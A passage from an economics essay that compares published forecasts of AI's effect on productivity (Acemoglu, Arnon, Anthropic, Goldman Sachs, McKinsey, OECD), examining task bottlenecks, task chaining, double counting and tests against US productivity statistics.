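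Bottlenecks of this kind also limit the TFP gain in any forecast that starts from a fixed exposed share, a limit the standard formula leaves out. The tasks Acemoglu counts as exposed account for 19.9% of wages, or 10.6% of all costs. If the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, an AI that did all of those tasks perfectly and for free would raise TFP by 12%, and no improvement in the AI could raise it further.

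The main objection to the bottleneck argument is that it assumes production needs a fixed set of tasks. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor makes this objection to Jones's model and expects AI to be general enough to handle the slow tasks too. In the fastest of Jones's main scenarios, economic growth rises to 13% a year by 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%. They disagree mainly about which tasks will stay slow and for how long. Present-day exposure ratings can't settle that, because they describe today's systems or software that raters can easily imagine.

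However, bottlenecks between tasks do not explain why Acemoglu's estimate is low, because a saving of 27% on 4.6% of labour costs is too small for the elasticity of substitution to make much difference. Bottlenecks matter far more for Anthropic's forecast, which the company has since rerun to include them.

### Why the order of the tasks matters

The formulas so far treat tasks as separate items that a forecaster can add up in any order. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a sequence of steps, every one of which somebody or something has to complete before there is any output. If AI does one step, a worker has to give it instructions, check the result and repeat until it succeeds. If AI does several consecutive steps as a *chain*, the worker checks only the last one, but the AI has to get all of them right:

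expected time for a chain = time to instruct and check once ÷ probability that every step succeeds

Their example has two easy steps and two hard ones. If we treat their units of time as hours, an easy step takes eight hours by hand or six hours to instruct and check, and AI succeeds 70% of the time. A hard step takes six hours by hand or three and a half to check, and AI succeeds 30% of the time. Doing all four steps by hand takes 28 hours.

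Using AI for a single easy step takes 6 ÷ 0.7 = 8.6 hours, compared with 8 by hand, so the firm uses no AI if easy and hard steps alternate. If the two easy steps are consecutive, a chain covers both in 6 ÷ (0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 hours instead of 16, which cuts the whole job from 28 hours to 24.2. AI saves 13% of the time in this job and none in the other, even though both jobs have the same steps with the same exposure.

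The two jobs would still differ with better AI. If AI succeeded on easy steps 90% of the time, it would save 10% of the hours in the alternating job and 31% in the clustered one. In the clustered job, raising the success rate from 50% to 60% saves no time, because the chain still takes longer than working by hand, but raising it from 60% to 70% saves nearly four hours. So a forecaster who sees no effect from one generation of models can't assume that the next will have none.

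Chains can also include steps that people do better. In another of their examples, AI is bad at a six-hour step that sits between two steps it usually gets right. Assigning each step to whoever does it in less time takes 35.4 hours. Letting AI run all three, with one check at the end, takes 15.6 hours, even though it often has to start again. So the exposed share can be too low as well as too high.

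These results depend on the assumption that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step. That seems optimistic when AI both collects the data for a report and writes it, since a reviewer has to check the data as well as the prose. Demirer and colleagues reply that chains are still worthwhile as long as the extra checking takes less time than doing the added step on its own.

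They also looked for chains in real work, using the human ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* and Anthropic's records of Claude use. Tasks that people do with AI are adjacent more often than chance would predict. Similar tasks are more likely to involve AI in workflows where the neighbouring tasks do too. Among workflows with the same share of exposed tasks, those whose exposed tasks are scattered use AI for less of their work. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they used a language model to order them, and also used business processes that practitioners had written out in sequence. Both orderings showed the same patterns. But neighbouring tasks are often similar, so a program that assigns each chat to one of several similar tasks could produce some of the clustering.

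Most trials measure the saving on one task at a time, which is a problem for GDP forecasts. The average saving from these trials will be too high for jobs in which exposed tasks are scattered, and too low for jobs in which AI can do many tasks in a row unsupervised.

### What the calculation leaves out

Acemoglu lists four ways AI can raise productivity: it can take over tasks, help people with tasks they still do, improve work that machines already do (such as an automated security check that begins to catch more attacks), and create new tasks. The 0.66% estimate covers the first two. Acemoglu leaves out improvements to existing automation, arguing that generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over.

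New tasks are a bigger omission, and Acemoglu includes the reorganisation of firms in this category. When a company redraws its jobs around AI, the resulting work may not resemble anything in O\*NET. Demirer and colleagues' model allows for some of this, although its list of steps is also fixed. In the short run, a firm can only decide which steps to give to AI, while in the long run it can also redraw the boundaries between jobs. In the model, better AI could make jobs broader or narrower, depending on how much skill it removes from the remaining work and how much it cuts the cost of handing work from one person to another.

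Acemoglu agrees that new tasks could raise productivity more than the channels in his estimate, but doubts that AI companies are trying to create them. In *AI Is Not Improving Productivity*, a February 2026 episode of the podcast Me, Myself, and AI, he still argued that current incentives favour automation. That is a forecast about what companies will do, and his calculation contains no evidence for it.

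Some new tasks would also raise GDP while making people worse off. Acemoglu's examples include deepfakes, misleading adverts, attacks on computer systems and the work of defending against them. To estimate the loss, Acemoglu uses a study of Instagram and TikTok, whose users would pay to keep the apps while everyone else has them but would prefer that nobody did. The study's figures imply revenue of about $53 per user per month and a welfare loss of about $19. If harmful new tasks added 2% to GDP, welfare would fall by 2% × 19 ÷ 53 = 0.72%. Acemoglu calls the exercise very speculative, and social media may be a poor guide to how people will use AI. But the calculation shows that adding new tasks to the forecast would not automatically make it a better measure of benefit.

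Critics say the estimate is small because it leaves out the most important channels. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply to the 2024 working paper, goes through the four channels and objects to what Acemoglu sets aside. Of the omitted channels, AI companies emphasise research. According to Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, many influential people in the industry, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, expect AI to affect the economy mainly by speeding up research.

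Epoch AI disagrees and expects most of the value to come from AI doing ordinary work throughout the economy. If so, leaving out science matters less, but that view doesn't support a forecast in which AI affects 4.6% of labour costs.

### Science within ten years

Acemoglu cites protein folding and new crystal structures as signs that AI could change how science works. His 2024 estimate leaves out this possibility because large advances of this sort "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame", that is, by 2034.

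This judgement about what AI can do in research aged badly within two years. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The next day, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) linked to it in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* as evidence that an explosion in capabilities is already happening. In an October discussion reprinted in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), Acemoglu credited current models with "impressive capabilities", much as the 2024 paper had, but suggested that AI companies may be creating "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence.

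But the estimate is of TFP, and a proof raises TFP only if somebody uses it to make something better or cheaper. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well. Oettl's (2026) conference slides, *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, list the conditions under which AI does best: too many possibilities to search exhaustively, a clear objective, and plenty of data or a way to simulate it. Designing a drug molecule can meet those conditions, but testing the drug takes more than ten years of clinical trials and about $2 billion.

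Research then has the same kind of bottleneck as the analyst's report. Suppose a drug takes four years to design and ten to test. If AI designs it ten times faster, the process takes 10.4 years instead of 14, and new drugs arrive 1.3 times as fast. A drug that AI designed in 2026 would reach patients in about 2036, after Acemoglu's decade has ended.

The United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep GDP per person growing at a constant rate, according to an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues cited in Google's *Economic Opportunity*. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the US think tank EIG, notes that the share of inventors in the workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 while productivity growth lagged. On Bloom's estimate, an AI that doubled US research effort once would provide the increase needed to keep growth constant for the next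 13 years. Growth would pick up if research effort doubled much faster than every 13 years.

Moll and Imas therefore accept the capabilities but still call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years. They think it would require five assumptions to hold together, including explosive technological progress from automated research and continued heavy spending on whatever AI automates. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline; growth of 4.7% would double GDP in 15 years. Although they are arguing against the optimists, their baseline is two to three points above the current rate of about 2%. That increase is roughly twenty times the 0.12 points a year implied by Acemoglu's GDP estimate.

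Acemoglu's argument for leaving science out is now best read as a claim that its gains will take time to arrive. That claim is strong for drugs, materials and anything else that needs physical trials. It is much weaker for software, because researchers can test a better algorithm in hours and use it to build the next AI system, which may then save more time on more tasks. Acemoglu's exposed share, feasibility share and saving all rest on evidence from 2024 or earlier, and his calculation keeps them fixed until 2034.

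## Why published estimates differ, and what they count twice

Forecasts of AI's contribution to annual labour productivity growth range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points, according to the economists Haskel and Corrado. The low figure is Acemoglu's. The high figure comes from a 2023 report by the consultancy McKinsey and probably covers much more than AI. McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* estimates that generative AI will contribute 0.1 to 0.6 points a year through 2040, or 0.5 to 3.4 points when combined with all other automation technologies. Using McKinsey's top figure for generative AI alone reduces the gap with Acemoglu's estimate from 29-fold to fivefold.

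The remaining differences come from the inputs and the formulas. In a few places, forecasters also count a gain twice or deduct twice for the same obstacle.

### Seven estimates, step by step

In 2023 Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, economists at Goldman Sachs, published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. They classed 13 of O\*NET's 39 broad work activities as exposed and assumed that AI could handle them up to level 4 on a seven-point difficulty scale. For the activity "getting information", level 4 is reviewing a budget and level 6 is studying international tax law. They excluded jobs done mostly outdoors or by physical labour. They estimated that a quarter of US work was exposed, weighted by employment rather than wages.

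Hatzius and colleagues based their estimate on how AI would affect workers, rather than multiplying that quarter by a saving measured in trials. They assumed that AI fully displaces 7% of workers, most of whom find slightly less productive jobs. They also assumed that another 63%, in partly exposed jobs, become more productive by 2 to 3 percentage points a year, about the gain found in studies of firms that adopted earlier kinds of AI.

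McKinsey estimated when generative AI could perform each of more than 2,100 detailed work activities, then modelled how quickly automation would become cheaper than labour and how quickly it would spread.

Aghion and Bunel's *AI and Growth* (2024) gives two estimates. One assumes that AI will raise productivity growth as much as past technological revolutions did, by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year, and uses no task data. The other applies Acemoglu's formula to their own reading of the evidence. A table of forecasts on the blog tecunningham (2025) lists their range as 0.68 to 1.3, so the 0.68 must come from the task formula.

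In *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief combined published task savings, exposure ratings and likely adoption rates, then added up the effects with a model they built in which industries buy from one another.

The table puts these estimates beside those of Acemoglu, Arnon and Anthropic. The last column converts each one to labour productivity growth.

| Estimate | Exposed work | Part of it that uses AI | Saving | Result as published | Labour productivity, points a year |
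|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% of US wages | 23% | 27% of labour costs | US TFP 0.66% higher after ten years | 0.1 |
| Arnon | 40% of US wages | 23%, phased in along an adoption curve | 25%, rising to 40% | US TFP 1.5% higher by 2035 | 0.2 |
| McKinsey | 60–70% of working time, with all technologies | Half of work activities automated between 2030 and 2060 | Not separate | World labour productivity up 0.1–0.6 points a year to 2040 | 0.1–0.6 |
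| Filippucci and colleagues | Published ratings | Likely adoption rates | Published studies | TFP up 0.25–0.6 points a year for ten years | 0.4–0.9 |
| Aghion and Bunel, task formula | Own reading of the evidence | Own reading | Own reading | Productivity up 0.68 points a year for ten years | 1.0 |
| Hatzius and colleagues | 25% of US work | Decade starts when half of firms use AI | 2–3 points a year in partly exposed jobs | US labour productivity up 1.5 points a year for ten years | 1.5 |
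| Anthropic | Tasks common in Claude chats | All, within ten years | About 80% | US labour productivity up 1.8 points a year for ten years | 1.8 |

For TFP forecasts, the last column uses a multiplier of 1.5 to allow for the extra capital that firms add. A chart in the OECD economists' column *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* (2024) uses the same multiplier. Acemoglu's multiplier is about 1.75, which is why Haskel and Corrado quote 0.12 for him and the table shows 0.1.

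### What the units hide

The estimates don't all cover the same ten years. Acemoglu's decade began in 2024, while Goldman's begins when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI. Hatzius and colleagues note that productivity took off about 20 years after the invention of the electric motor, and again about 20 years after the personal computer. Only about a quarter of American firms now use AI, so on that measure the decade covered by Goldman's 1.5-point estimate hasn't started.

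A later Goldman Sachs forecast, *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, shows how much the timing matters. Briggs and Devesh Kodnani still expect AI to automate about 25% of tasks in advanced economies eventually, but they forecast that it will add 0.4 percentage points to US growth by 2034, about a quarter of the 2023 figure.

Some estimates give a change in the level of GDP, and others give a change in its growth rate. Hatzius and colleagues wrote that AI could "eventually increase annual global GDP by 7%", meaning that world GDP would end up 7%, or almost $7 trillion, higher than otherwise, not that it would grow by an extra 7% every year. The 7% also looks low next to their estimate that AI would add 1.4 points a year to productivity growth across the countries they cover, which would compound to about 15% over ten years. They expect a later effect in emerging economies, which may explain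 the difference, but they don't show how they got from one figure to the other.

Arnon's 1.5% is also a level, not a growth rate. AI's yearly contribution to growth is 0.01 percentage points in 2025, peaks at about 0.2 in the early 2030s and settles below 0.04. It would be a mistake to extend a ten-year average from any of these forecasts into the following decade, because most of the gain comes from a one-off change in how people do existing tasks.

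Another reason the OECD estimates are easy to misquote is that the 2024 range for labour productivity is almost identical to a later range for TFP. The 2024 version gave 0.25 to 0.6 points a year for TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 for labour productivity. A later version gives 0.3 to 0.9 points for TFP, according to its abstract as quoted by the Japanese blogger himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?*. The top TFP estimate therefore rose by half between the two versions.

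### The same ratings, twice the exposure

Acemoglu and Arnon start from the same data, GPT-4's ratings of how much of each task AI could do. Arnon nevertheless finds 40% of US wages exposed and Acemoglu 19.9%. (Arnon also reports that 42% of jobs are exposed, but that is a count of jobs in which AI could do at least half of the activities, so it is not comparable with a share of wages.)

Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five categories and, for convenience, gave them evenly spaced scores: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Arnon argues that Acemoglu read these scores as percentages. Acemoglu counts a task as exposed only if AI could do more than half of it, which excludes the middle category because its score is exactly 0.5. But Eloundou and colleagues defined that category as tasks of which AI could do 50% to 90%.

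| Part of the task AI could do | Original score | Acemoglu's weight | Arnon's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Under 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 50–90% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 90–99% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Exposed share of wages** | 38% | 19.9% | 40% |

Arnon's reading follows the original definitions more closely, although he notes that Eloundou and colleagues do not clearly state the exact bounds.

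The table's figures can be used to split the gap roughly. If nearly all of Acemoglu's exposed work is in the 90–99% category, raising its weight from 0.75 to 0.95 lifts the exposed share from 19.9% to about 25%, which closes about a quarter of the gap. The other 15 points, about three-quarters, then come from how the middle category is treated.

Using an exposed share of 40% in Acemoglu's formula, with everything else unchanged, doubles the TFP gain from 0.66% to 1.3%. Arnon also tried including tasks of which AI could do less than half, at a weight of 0.25. This raises the exposed share to 48% and the estimated TFP gain by 2075 from 3.7% to 4.4%.

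Arnon's forecast is higher partly because of exposure, and partly because he assumes that AI will keep improving and that the exposed industries will grow faster than the rest. With today's inputs and a labour share of 0.57, full adoption would raise TFP by 0.40 × 0.23 × 0.25 × 0.57 = 1.3%, but his forecast reaches 1.5% by 2035, before adoption is complete. In his forecast, the affected share of GDP rises from just under 10% to around 15% over two decades, and the saving rises from 25% to 40%.

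### Anthropic's 1.8 points, and the revisions

Anthropic's 2025 estimate of 1.8 points a year is often cited without the revisions that followed. In January 2026, Appel and colleagues repeated the calculation for Anthropic with a million conversations, ten times as many as before, and again got 1.8.

That agreement is not independent confirmation, because Appel and colleagues chose their cut-off to reproduce the earlier result. A larger sample contains many more rare tasks, so they had to decide how often a task must appear before it counts, and they settled on 200 conversations in a million. Without that cut-off, counting tasks with as few as 15 conversations, the estimate would be about 5 points a year, almost three times as high. Some cut-off is sensible, since 15 conversations in a million are poor evidence that a whole economy could use AI for a task, but 200 are not much better.

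The calculation also gave 1.8 when run on API records. API use covers fewer tasks but saves more time on each, and these differences roughly cancel. This match is better evidence than the first one, though it relies on the same cut-off and the same kind of time estimates by Claude.

Appel and colleagues then adjusted for failed tasks and bottlenecks. For bottlenecks, they assumed an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the tasks in each occupation.

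| Labour productivity, points a year | Claude's chat site | API |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Failed tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Bottlenecks | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Failed tasks and bottlenecks | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Easy substitution (elasticity of 1.5) | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Allowing for failure cuts the chat-site estimate by a third if there are no bottlenecks, but only by about a tenth if there are. When slow tasks already hold back the whole job, making the fast ones ten times faster instead of five times faster makes little difference.

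The adjustment for failure is also mild. Appel and colleagues multiply the logarithm of each speed-up by the share of attempts that succeed. If a task takes an hour by hand and six minutes with Claude, and Claude succeeds two times out of three, their method treats it as a 13-minute task. But if the worker has to redo every failed attempt by hand, the average is 6 + ⅓ × 60 = 26 minutes. If every task were like this, the estimate would fall from 1.8 points to about 0.65, rather than the 1.2 their method gives. Appel and colleagues say that other adjustments are possible, and that theirs suits workers who use AI only for the parts of a task where it is effective. A failed draft may also save some time, so the right figure is probably between 0.65 and 1.2.

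They expect success rates and the range of tasks to increase as models improve, which would raise all the figures in the table. The records date from November 2025, and Anthropic has released much stronger models since.

### Where the sixteen-fold gap comes from

Neither Acemoglu nor Anthropic breaks down the gap between their estimates of AI's ten-year TFP gain, 0.66% and 10.8% respectively. The breakdown below is reconstructed from their published inputs.

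Anthropic multiplies each task's share of wages by the natural logarithm of its speed-up, then adds up the results to get 18% over ten years. An 80% time saving is a fivefold speed-up, whose natural logarithm is 1.61, so the tasks Anthropic counts must account for about 18% ÷ 1.61 = 11% of wages.

| Source of the gap | Acemoglu | Anthropic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving per task | 27% | 80% | 3.0 |
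| How the formula counts that saving | 0.27 | 1.61 | 2.0 (beyond the row above) |
| Share of wages where people use AI | 4.6% | 11% | 2.4 |
| Labour share | 0.535 | 0.60 | 1.1 |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **10.8%** | **16** |

(Anthropic's text gives a labour share of 0.64, but 0.60 is the value that turns 1.8 points of labour productivity into its 1.08 points of TFP.)

Using Acemoglu's 27% saving per task would cut Anthropic's forecast from 10.8% to 1.8%, a factor of six. Half of that factor comes from Claude's time estimates and the rest from the log formula. Using Acemoglu's share of work covered, 4.6% of wages, would instead cut the forecast to 4.4%, a factor of 2.4.

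The split between coverage and savings depends somewhat on the size of the saving. Appel and colleagues report average speed-ups of nine to twelve times on the chat site, depending on how much education the request requires. A tenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic's tasks cover only 8% of wages. The ratio would then be 1.7 for coverage and about 8.5 for savings.

Anthropic's forecast starts with a smaller share of wages than the 19.9% that Acemoglu counts as exposed. It ends up with a larger share because Acemoglu then keeps only 23% of the exposed work, or about 4.6% of wages, while Anthropic keeps its whole share.

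In *The AI Productivity Gap*, Adhikari (2026) concludes instead that both forecasts cover 18–20% of wages and that almost the whole gap comes from the speed-ups. The arithmetic doesn't support this. Speed-ups of nine to twelve times on 18–20% of wages would raise labour productivity by 4 to 5 points a year, not 1.8. Adhikari's own table also shows a difference in coverage, because Acemoglu applies a feasibility share and Anthropic does not.

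Adhikari omits the feasibility share on the grounds that people who already use Claude for a task have decided it is worth it. That is reasonable for those people, but a task that makes up 0.02% of Claude conversations passes Anthropic's cut-off, and the forecast then assumes that everyone in the economy who does the task will use AI for it.

Adhikari is more persuasive on why the speed-ups differ so much: people choose tasks that suit Claude, Claude rates its own contribution, and models have improved since the early trials. The improvement in models would make part of the gap real.

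### Gains counted twice

Double counting means adding the same gain twice, which makes a forecast too high.

McKinsey valued 63 specific business uses of generative AI, such as drafting marketing emails, at $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year worldwide. Its broader estimate of $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion also includes productivity gains across all other knowledge work. The two totals overlap because when a company spends less on marketing staff, those staff also produce more per hour.

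McKinsey subtracts this overlap, so the larger total does not double-count it. Other knowledge work accounts for the $3.5 trillion difference between the two totals at both ends of the range. Adding the two published totals gives $8.7 trillion to $12.3 trillion, which is 43% to 56% too high.

McKinsey's total may also count revenue that firms take from each other. Its business uses include extra revenue from better marketing. If a shop's personalised emails win customers from the shop next door, one shop's revenue rises and the other's falls, and GDP hardly changes. McKinsey removes only the cost reductions that it has already counted as labour productivity, so this revenue would stay in the total. Any overstatement is less than the $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion that all the business uses are worth together, and probably much less, since many of them cut costs rather than raise revenue.

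Hatzius and colleagues at Goldman add together the labour costs that firms save by replacing workers, the higher productivity of the workers who stay, and the output of displaced workers in new jobs. They estimate the second effect from studies of productivity growth at firms that adopted AI. But output per worker also rises when a firm replaces some of its staff and produces the same amount. If the studies include such firms, the figure for the workers who stay already includes some of the saving from displacement.

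Goldman's own scenarios imply that this overlap adds at most 0.3 points to its estimate of 1.5 points a year, or a fifth of the total. With no displacement at all, the estimate is still 1.2 in the text and 1.3 in the accompanying chart. Assumptions about what AI can do matter much more. The estimate falls to 0.3 points if AI can handle only tasks as simple as skimming a short article for its main point, and rises to 2.9 if it can analyse the cost of medical services for every US hospital.

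A forecaster can multiply a TFP gain by about 1.5 to allow for investment. Doing the same to a labour productivity gain counts the investment twice, because that figure already includes it. In the clerks-and-builders economy, TFP rises by 2.3% and labour productivity by 3.9%. Dividing the 3.9% by the labour share again would give 6.5%, which is 67% too high.

Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 points already includes the extra capital, as Appel and colleagues state in a note. Multiplying it by 1.5 would count that capital twice and raise the estimate to 2.7 points. The OECD economists avoid this in their chart by applying the multiplier only to forecasts of total factor productivity.

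Aghion and Bunel's comparison with past technologies could also lead to double counting. If the historical gains of 0.8 to 1.3 points are increases in output per hour, they already include the effect of the machines that firms bought at the time. Converting them as if they were TFP gains would count that effect again and raise the range to 1.2 to 2.0 points.

Arnon, by contrast, reports the same 1.5% for both TFP and GDP. Adding the usual allowance for investment would raise his estimate of the GDP gain by 2035 to 2.3%, or to 2.6% with Acemoglu's multiplier.

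Anthropic gets 1.8 points from Claude chat conversations and 1.8 from API records. Adding them to get 3.6 would count many tasks twice, because the two calculations share those tasks and each already assumes that the whole economy adopts AI for the tasks it counts.

### Obstacles subtracted twice

Double discounting, or applying the same reduction twice, makes a forecast too low. It is hard to notice because a chain of cautious assumptions looks like good practice. Readers can test for it by checking what each percentage is a percentage of.

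Suppose 100 hours of work are exposed to AI, meaning AI could speed them up. A chatbot is enough for 40 of them, and the other 60 need extra software, which exists for half of them. AI is then available for 70 hours. If workers use it for 35, the adoption rate is 50% of the available hours but 35% of all exposed hours. Both 70 × 50% and 100 × 35% correctly give 35 hours. A forecaster who multiplies the 70 available hours by the 35% adoption rate gets 24.5 hours, which is 30% too low.

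Forecasts that use the beta score can discount for missing software twice. The score gives half weight to tasks that AI can speed up only with additional software, which lowers the exposed share of tasks in GPT-4's 2023 ratings from 55% to 34%. If the adoption rate applied later also allows for missing software, the forecast is up to 38% too low. With the newer ratings by Mouchel and colleagues, which put fewer tasks in the half-weight group, the error would be 16% to 28%.

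The half weight is valid if the forecaster measures adoption only where the software exists. Surveys of workers or hours rarely measure it this way, because they cover everyone, including people whose employers could not buy a suitable tool. Acemoglu and Arnon avoid this double counting by using the five automation categories instead of beta.

Arnon multiplies exposure by both a feasibility share and an adoption rate. The two definitions don't overlap, because his adoption rate is a share of the profitable tasks only.

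Arnon's historical adoption data could still lead a forecaster to subtract for the same people twice. The series mostly count all workers or firms, and many of the people who had no computer at work after ten years had no profitable use for one. The 23% feasibility share already excludes unprofitable uses, so multiplying it by a raw adoption rate of 45% would cut the forecast by up to 55%, partly by double counting. Arnon mostly avoids this by assuming that AI eventually reaches almost all of the profitable tasks. If he had used 45%, today's inputs would give a TFP gain of only 0.6%.

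Acemoglu and Arnon both weight each task by the part of it that AI could do, then multiply by a saving that researchers measured over whole tasks. This can lower the estimate twice for the parts AI can't do. In Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, for example, the 40% saving is a cut in the total time for a piece of writing, including any parts that ChatGPT could not help with.

If AI could do 70% of a one-hour task, a 25% saving on the whole task would be 15 minutes. Arnon's method applies the 25% only to the 42 minutes of work that AI could do, which gives 10.5 minutes.

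If the exposed tasks are split among the categories as estimated earlier, removing the weights would raise Arnon's exposed share from 40% to about 48% and his forecast by a fifth. It would raise Acemoglu's exposed share from 19.9% to about 27% and his TFP gain from 0.66% to about 0.9%. The weights would be right if the savings came from studies of only the parts of a task that AI can do, but the savings would then be much larger than 25%.

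The 2023 rubric counts a task as exposed only if AI cuts the time it takes by at least 50%, so it excludes tasks where AI would cut the time by 40%. A forecaster who then assumes a 27% time saving on the exposed tasks implies that AI helps less with them than with some of the excluded ones. On Arnon's reading, Acemoglu's selection is even stricter, because he counts only tasks of which AI could do at least 90%.

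This is defensible because the ratings describe what AI could do with good tools, while trials measure what people achieved with the tools they had. But a forecast for 2034 should allow for better tools. Half of Acemoglu's 27% also comes from customer service, where chats became about 9% shorter. That work would fail the halving test if raters judged it by those results.

A forecaster can make the task list and the assumed saving consistent by changing either one. Acemoglu's strict list, with the 50% saving per task that the rubric requires, gives a TFP gain of 1.2%. Arnon's widest list, which counts 48% of wages as exposed, gives 1.6% with the 27% saving. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66% is about half of either figure.

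Anthropic's revised estimates carry a smaller risk of double counting, because they may count some checking time against AI twice. Claude's estimate of the time a user spends was meant to include reviewing the answer, and Appel and colleagues adjust for failed tasks partly because workers must check AI output. The overlap is probably small, since the whole adjustment lowers the estimates by a third to nearly a half, and most of that reduction is for work that Claude got wrong.

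Most of the possible double discounts are in the low forecasts, while the highest forecasts leave out most of the obstacles, so correcting both brings the forecasts closer together. Acemoglu's formula gives a TFP gain of 2.5% over ten years with Arnon's 40% exposed share and a 50% saving. Anthropic's estimate is 3.6% to 4.8% when it includes both bottlenecks and failed tasks, which is less than twice as high. However, the 2.5% still relies on a feasibility share from computer vision, and the higher figures rely on Claude's own estimates of time saved.

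## Tests against jobs and productivity data

Showing which end of the forecasts' range is nearer the truth takes data the forecasters didn't use, not just corrections to the forecasts. A forecast of AI's contribution compares an economy with AI to the same economy without it, but statisticians observe only the economy with AI. A useful test therefore needs a result that is likely under one forecast and very unlikely under another, and some reason to think that AI caused it.

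Few results from 2026 can test these forecasts. Arnon expects AI to have added almost nothing so far, and the ten-year period in Goldman's forecast hasn't begun, so weak data today would count against neither. A large gain that economists could trace to AI would count against Acemoglu's low forecast.

### How much the figures move on their own

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in US nonfarm businesses grew by 2.1% in 2021, fell by 1.5% in 2022, and grew by 2.0%, 3.0% and 2.2% over the next three years. Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect is 0.12 percentage points a year for output per hour, or 0.07 points for total factor productivity.

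Ordinary revisions to US productivity data are larger than the yearly effect Acemoglu estimates. In early November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that productivity had grown at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). Five weeks later it raised the figure to 4.9% (Reuters, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, 2026). Growth over the year to that quarter was revised from 2.1% to 2.4%, a change two and a half times the size of Acemoglu's yearly effect. The bureau also cut its first-quarter figure from 0.8% to 0.3% (Quartz, 2026).

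A rough calculation shows how long a gain would take to emerge from this noise. Suppose a researcher compares average growth over some years before AI with average growth over the same number of years after it, and wants the gain to be at least twice the standard error of the difference. Then:

years needed on each side = 8 × (typical yearly swing ÷ gain)²

The standard deviation of annual growth was about 1.8 percentage points in 2021–2025. It was about 0.5 points excluding 2022, when hours worked jumped by 4% as the economy reopened.

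| Gain in labour productivity growth | Years needed, swing of 0.5 | Years needed, swing of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 points (Acemoglu) | 139 | 1,800 |
| 0.5 points | 8 | 104 |
| 1.5 points (Goldman Sachs) | 1 | 12 |
| 1.8 points (Anthropic) | 1 | 8 |

Five years of data is too little to estimate the swing precisely, so the exact numbers don't matter much. But if Acemoglu is right, economists will never be able to confirm his estimate from national statistics. At most, they will find no sign of a larger effect.

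The formula also overstates how easily the data can test the bigger forecasts, because it assumes that only AI changes the underlying trend. Productivity grew by 1.5% a year between late 2007 and late 2019 and has grown by more than 2% a year since, a period that began three years before ChatGPT's release. A gain of 1.5 points would show up in the data, but economists would still have to work out what caused it.

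### What economists attribute to AI

US labour productivity grew by about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. This increase of 1.1 percentage points is roughly what the optimistic forecasts predicted.

However, productivity took off before most companies had adopted AI, as Axios noted in *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), staff economists at the Federal Reserve Board judge AI's effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far. They think the pickup probably reflects factors that were at work before generative AI spread, but they expect AI to have large and persistent effects later.

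A second problem is that time saved on tasks should raise total factor productivity (TFP), but the San Francisco Fed's TFP index has grown only modestly while labour productivity has surged. In *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Abdelrahman and Foerster, economists at that bank, find no strong evidence yet of a lasting shift to higher productivity growth. They add that the early 1990s produced similarly mixed signals shortly before a long productivity boom.

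Industry data offer more support for an AI effect, at least in how industries rank. Çakır Melek and Miller of the Kansas City Fed found in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (2026) that industries with more AI adoption had faster productivity growth, but that adoption explained little of the change in the national total. A few industries accounted for most of the gains. Productivity in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, according to the FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector uses AI heavily, so this growth is consistent with an early AI effect. But its hiring boom ended in 2022, and cutting staff raises output per hour for a while with or without AI.

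Some economists read the evidence more favourably. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, changed his mind in March 2026, when a large upward revision persuaded him that AI gains were starting to appear in the aggregate data. Erik Brynjolfsson has argued that the US is moving from an investment phase, in which firms spend money and time reorganising around AI and see little return, to a "harvest phase". The blog post that quotes him, geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, also quotes Daniel Rock, who co-wrote *GPTs are GPTs*. Rock thinks the AI now visible in the statistics is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to show up. If he is right, the productivity pickup is not evidence for forecasts based on exposure to chatbots.

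The US national accounts have no line for AI, so two economists at the agency that compiles them estimated its effect indirectly from industry data (Highfill and Samuels, 2026, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*). In their baseline model, AI raises productivity. Better accounting might eventually make the effect easier to measure.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

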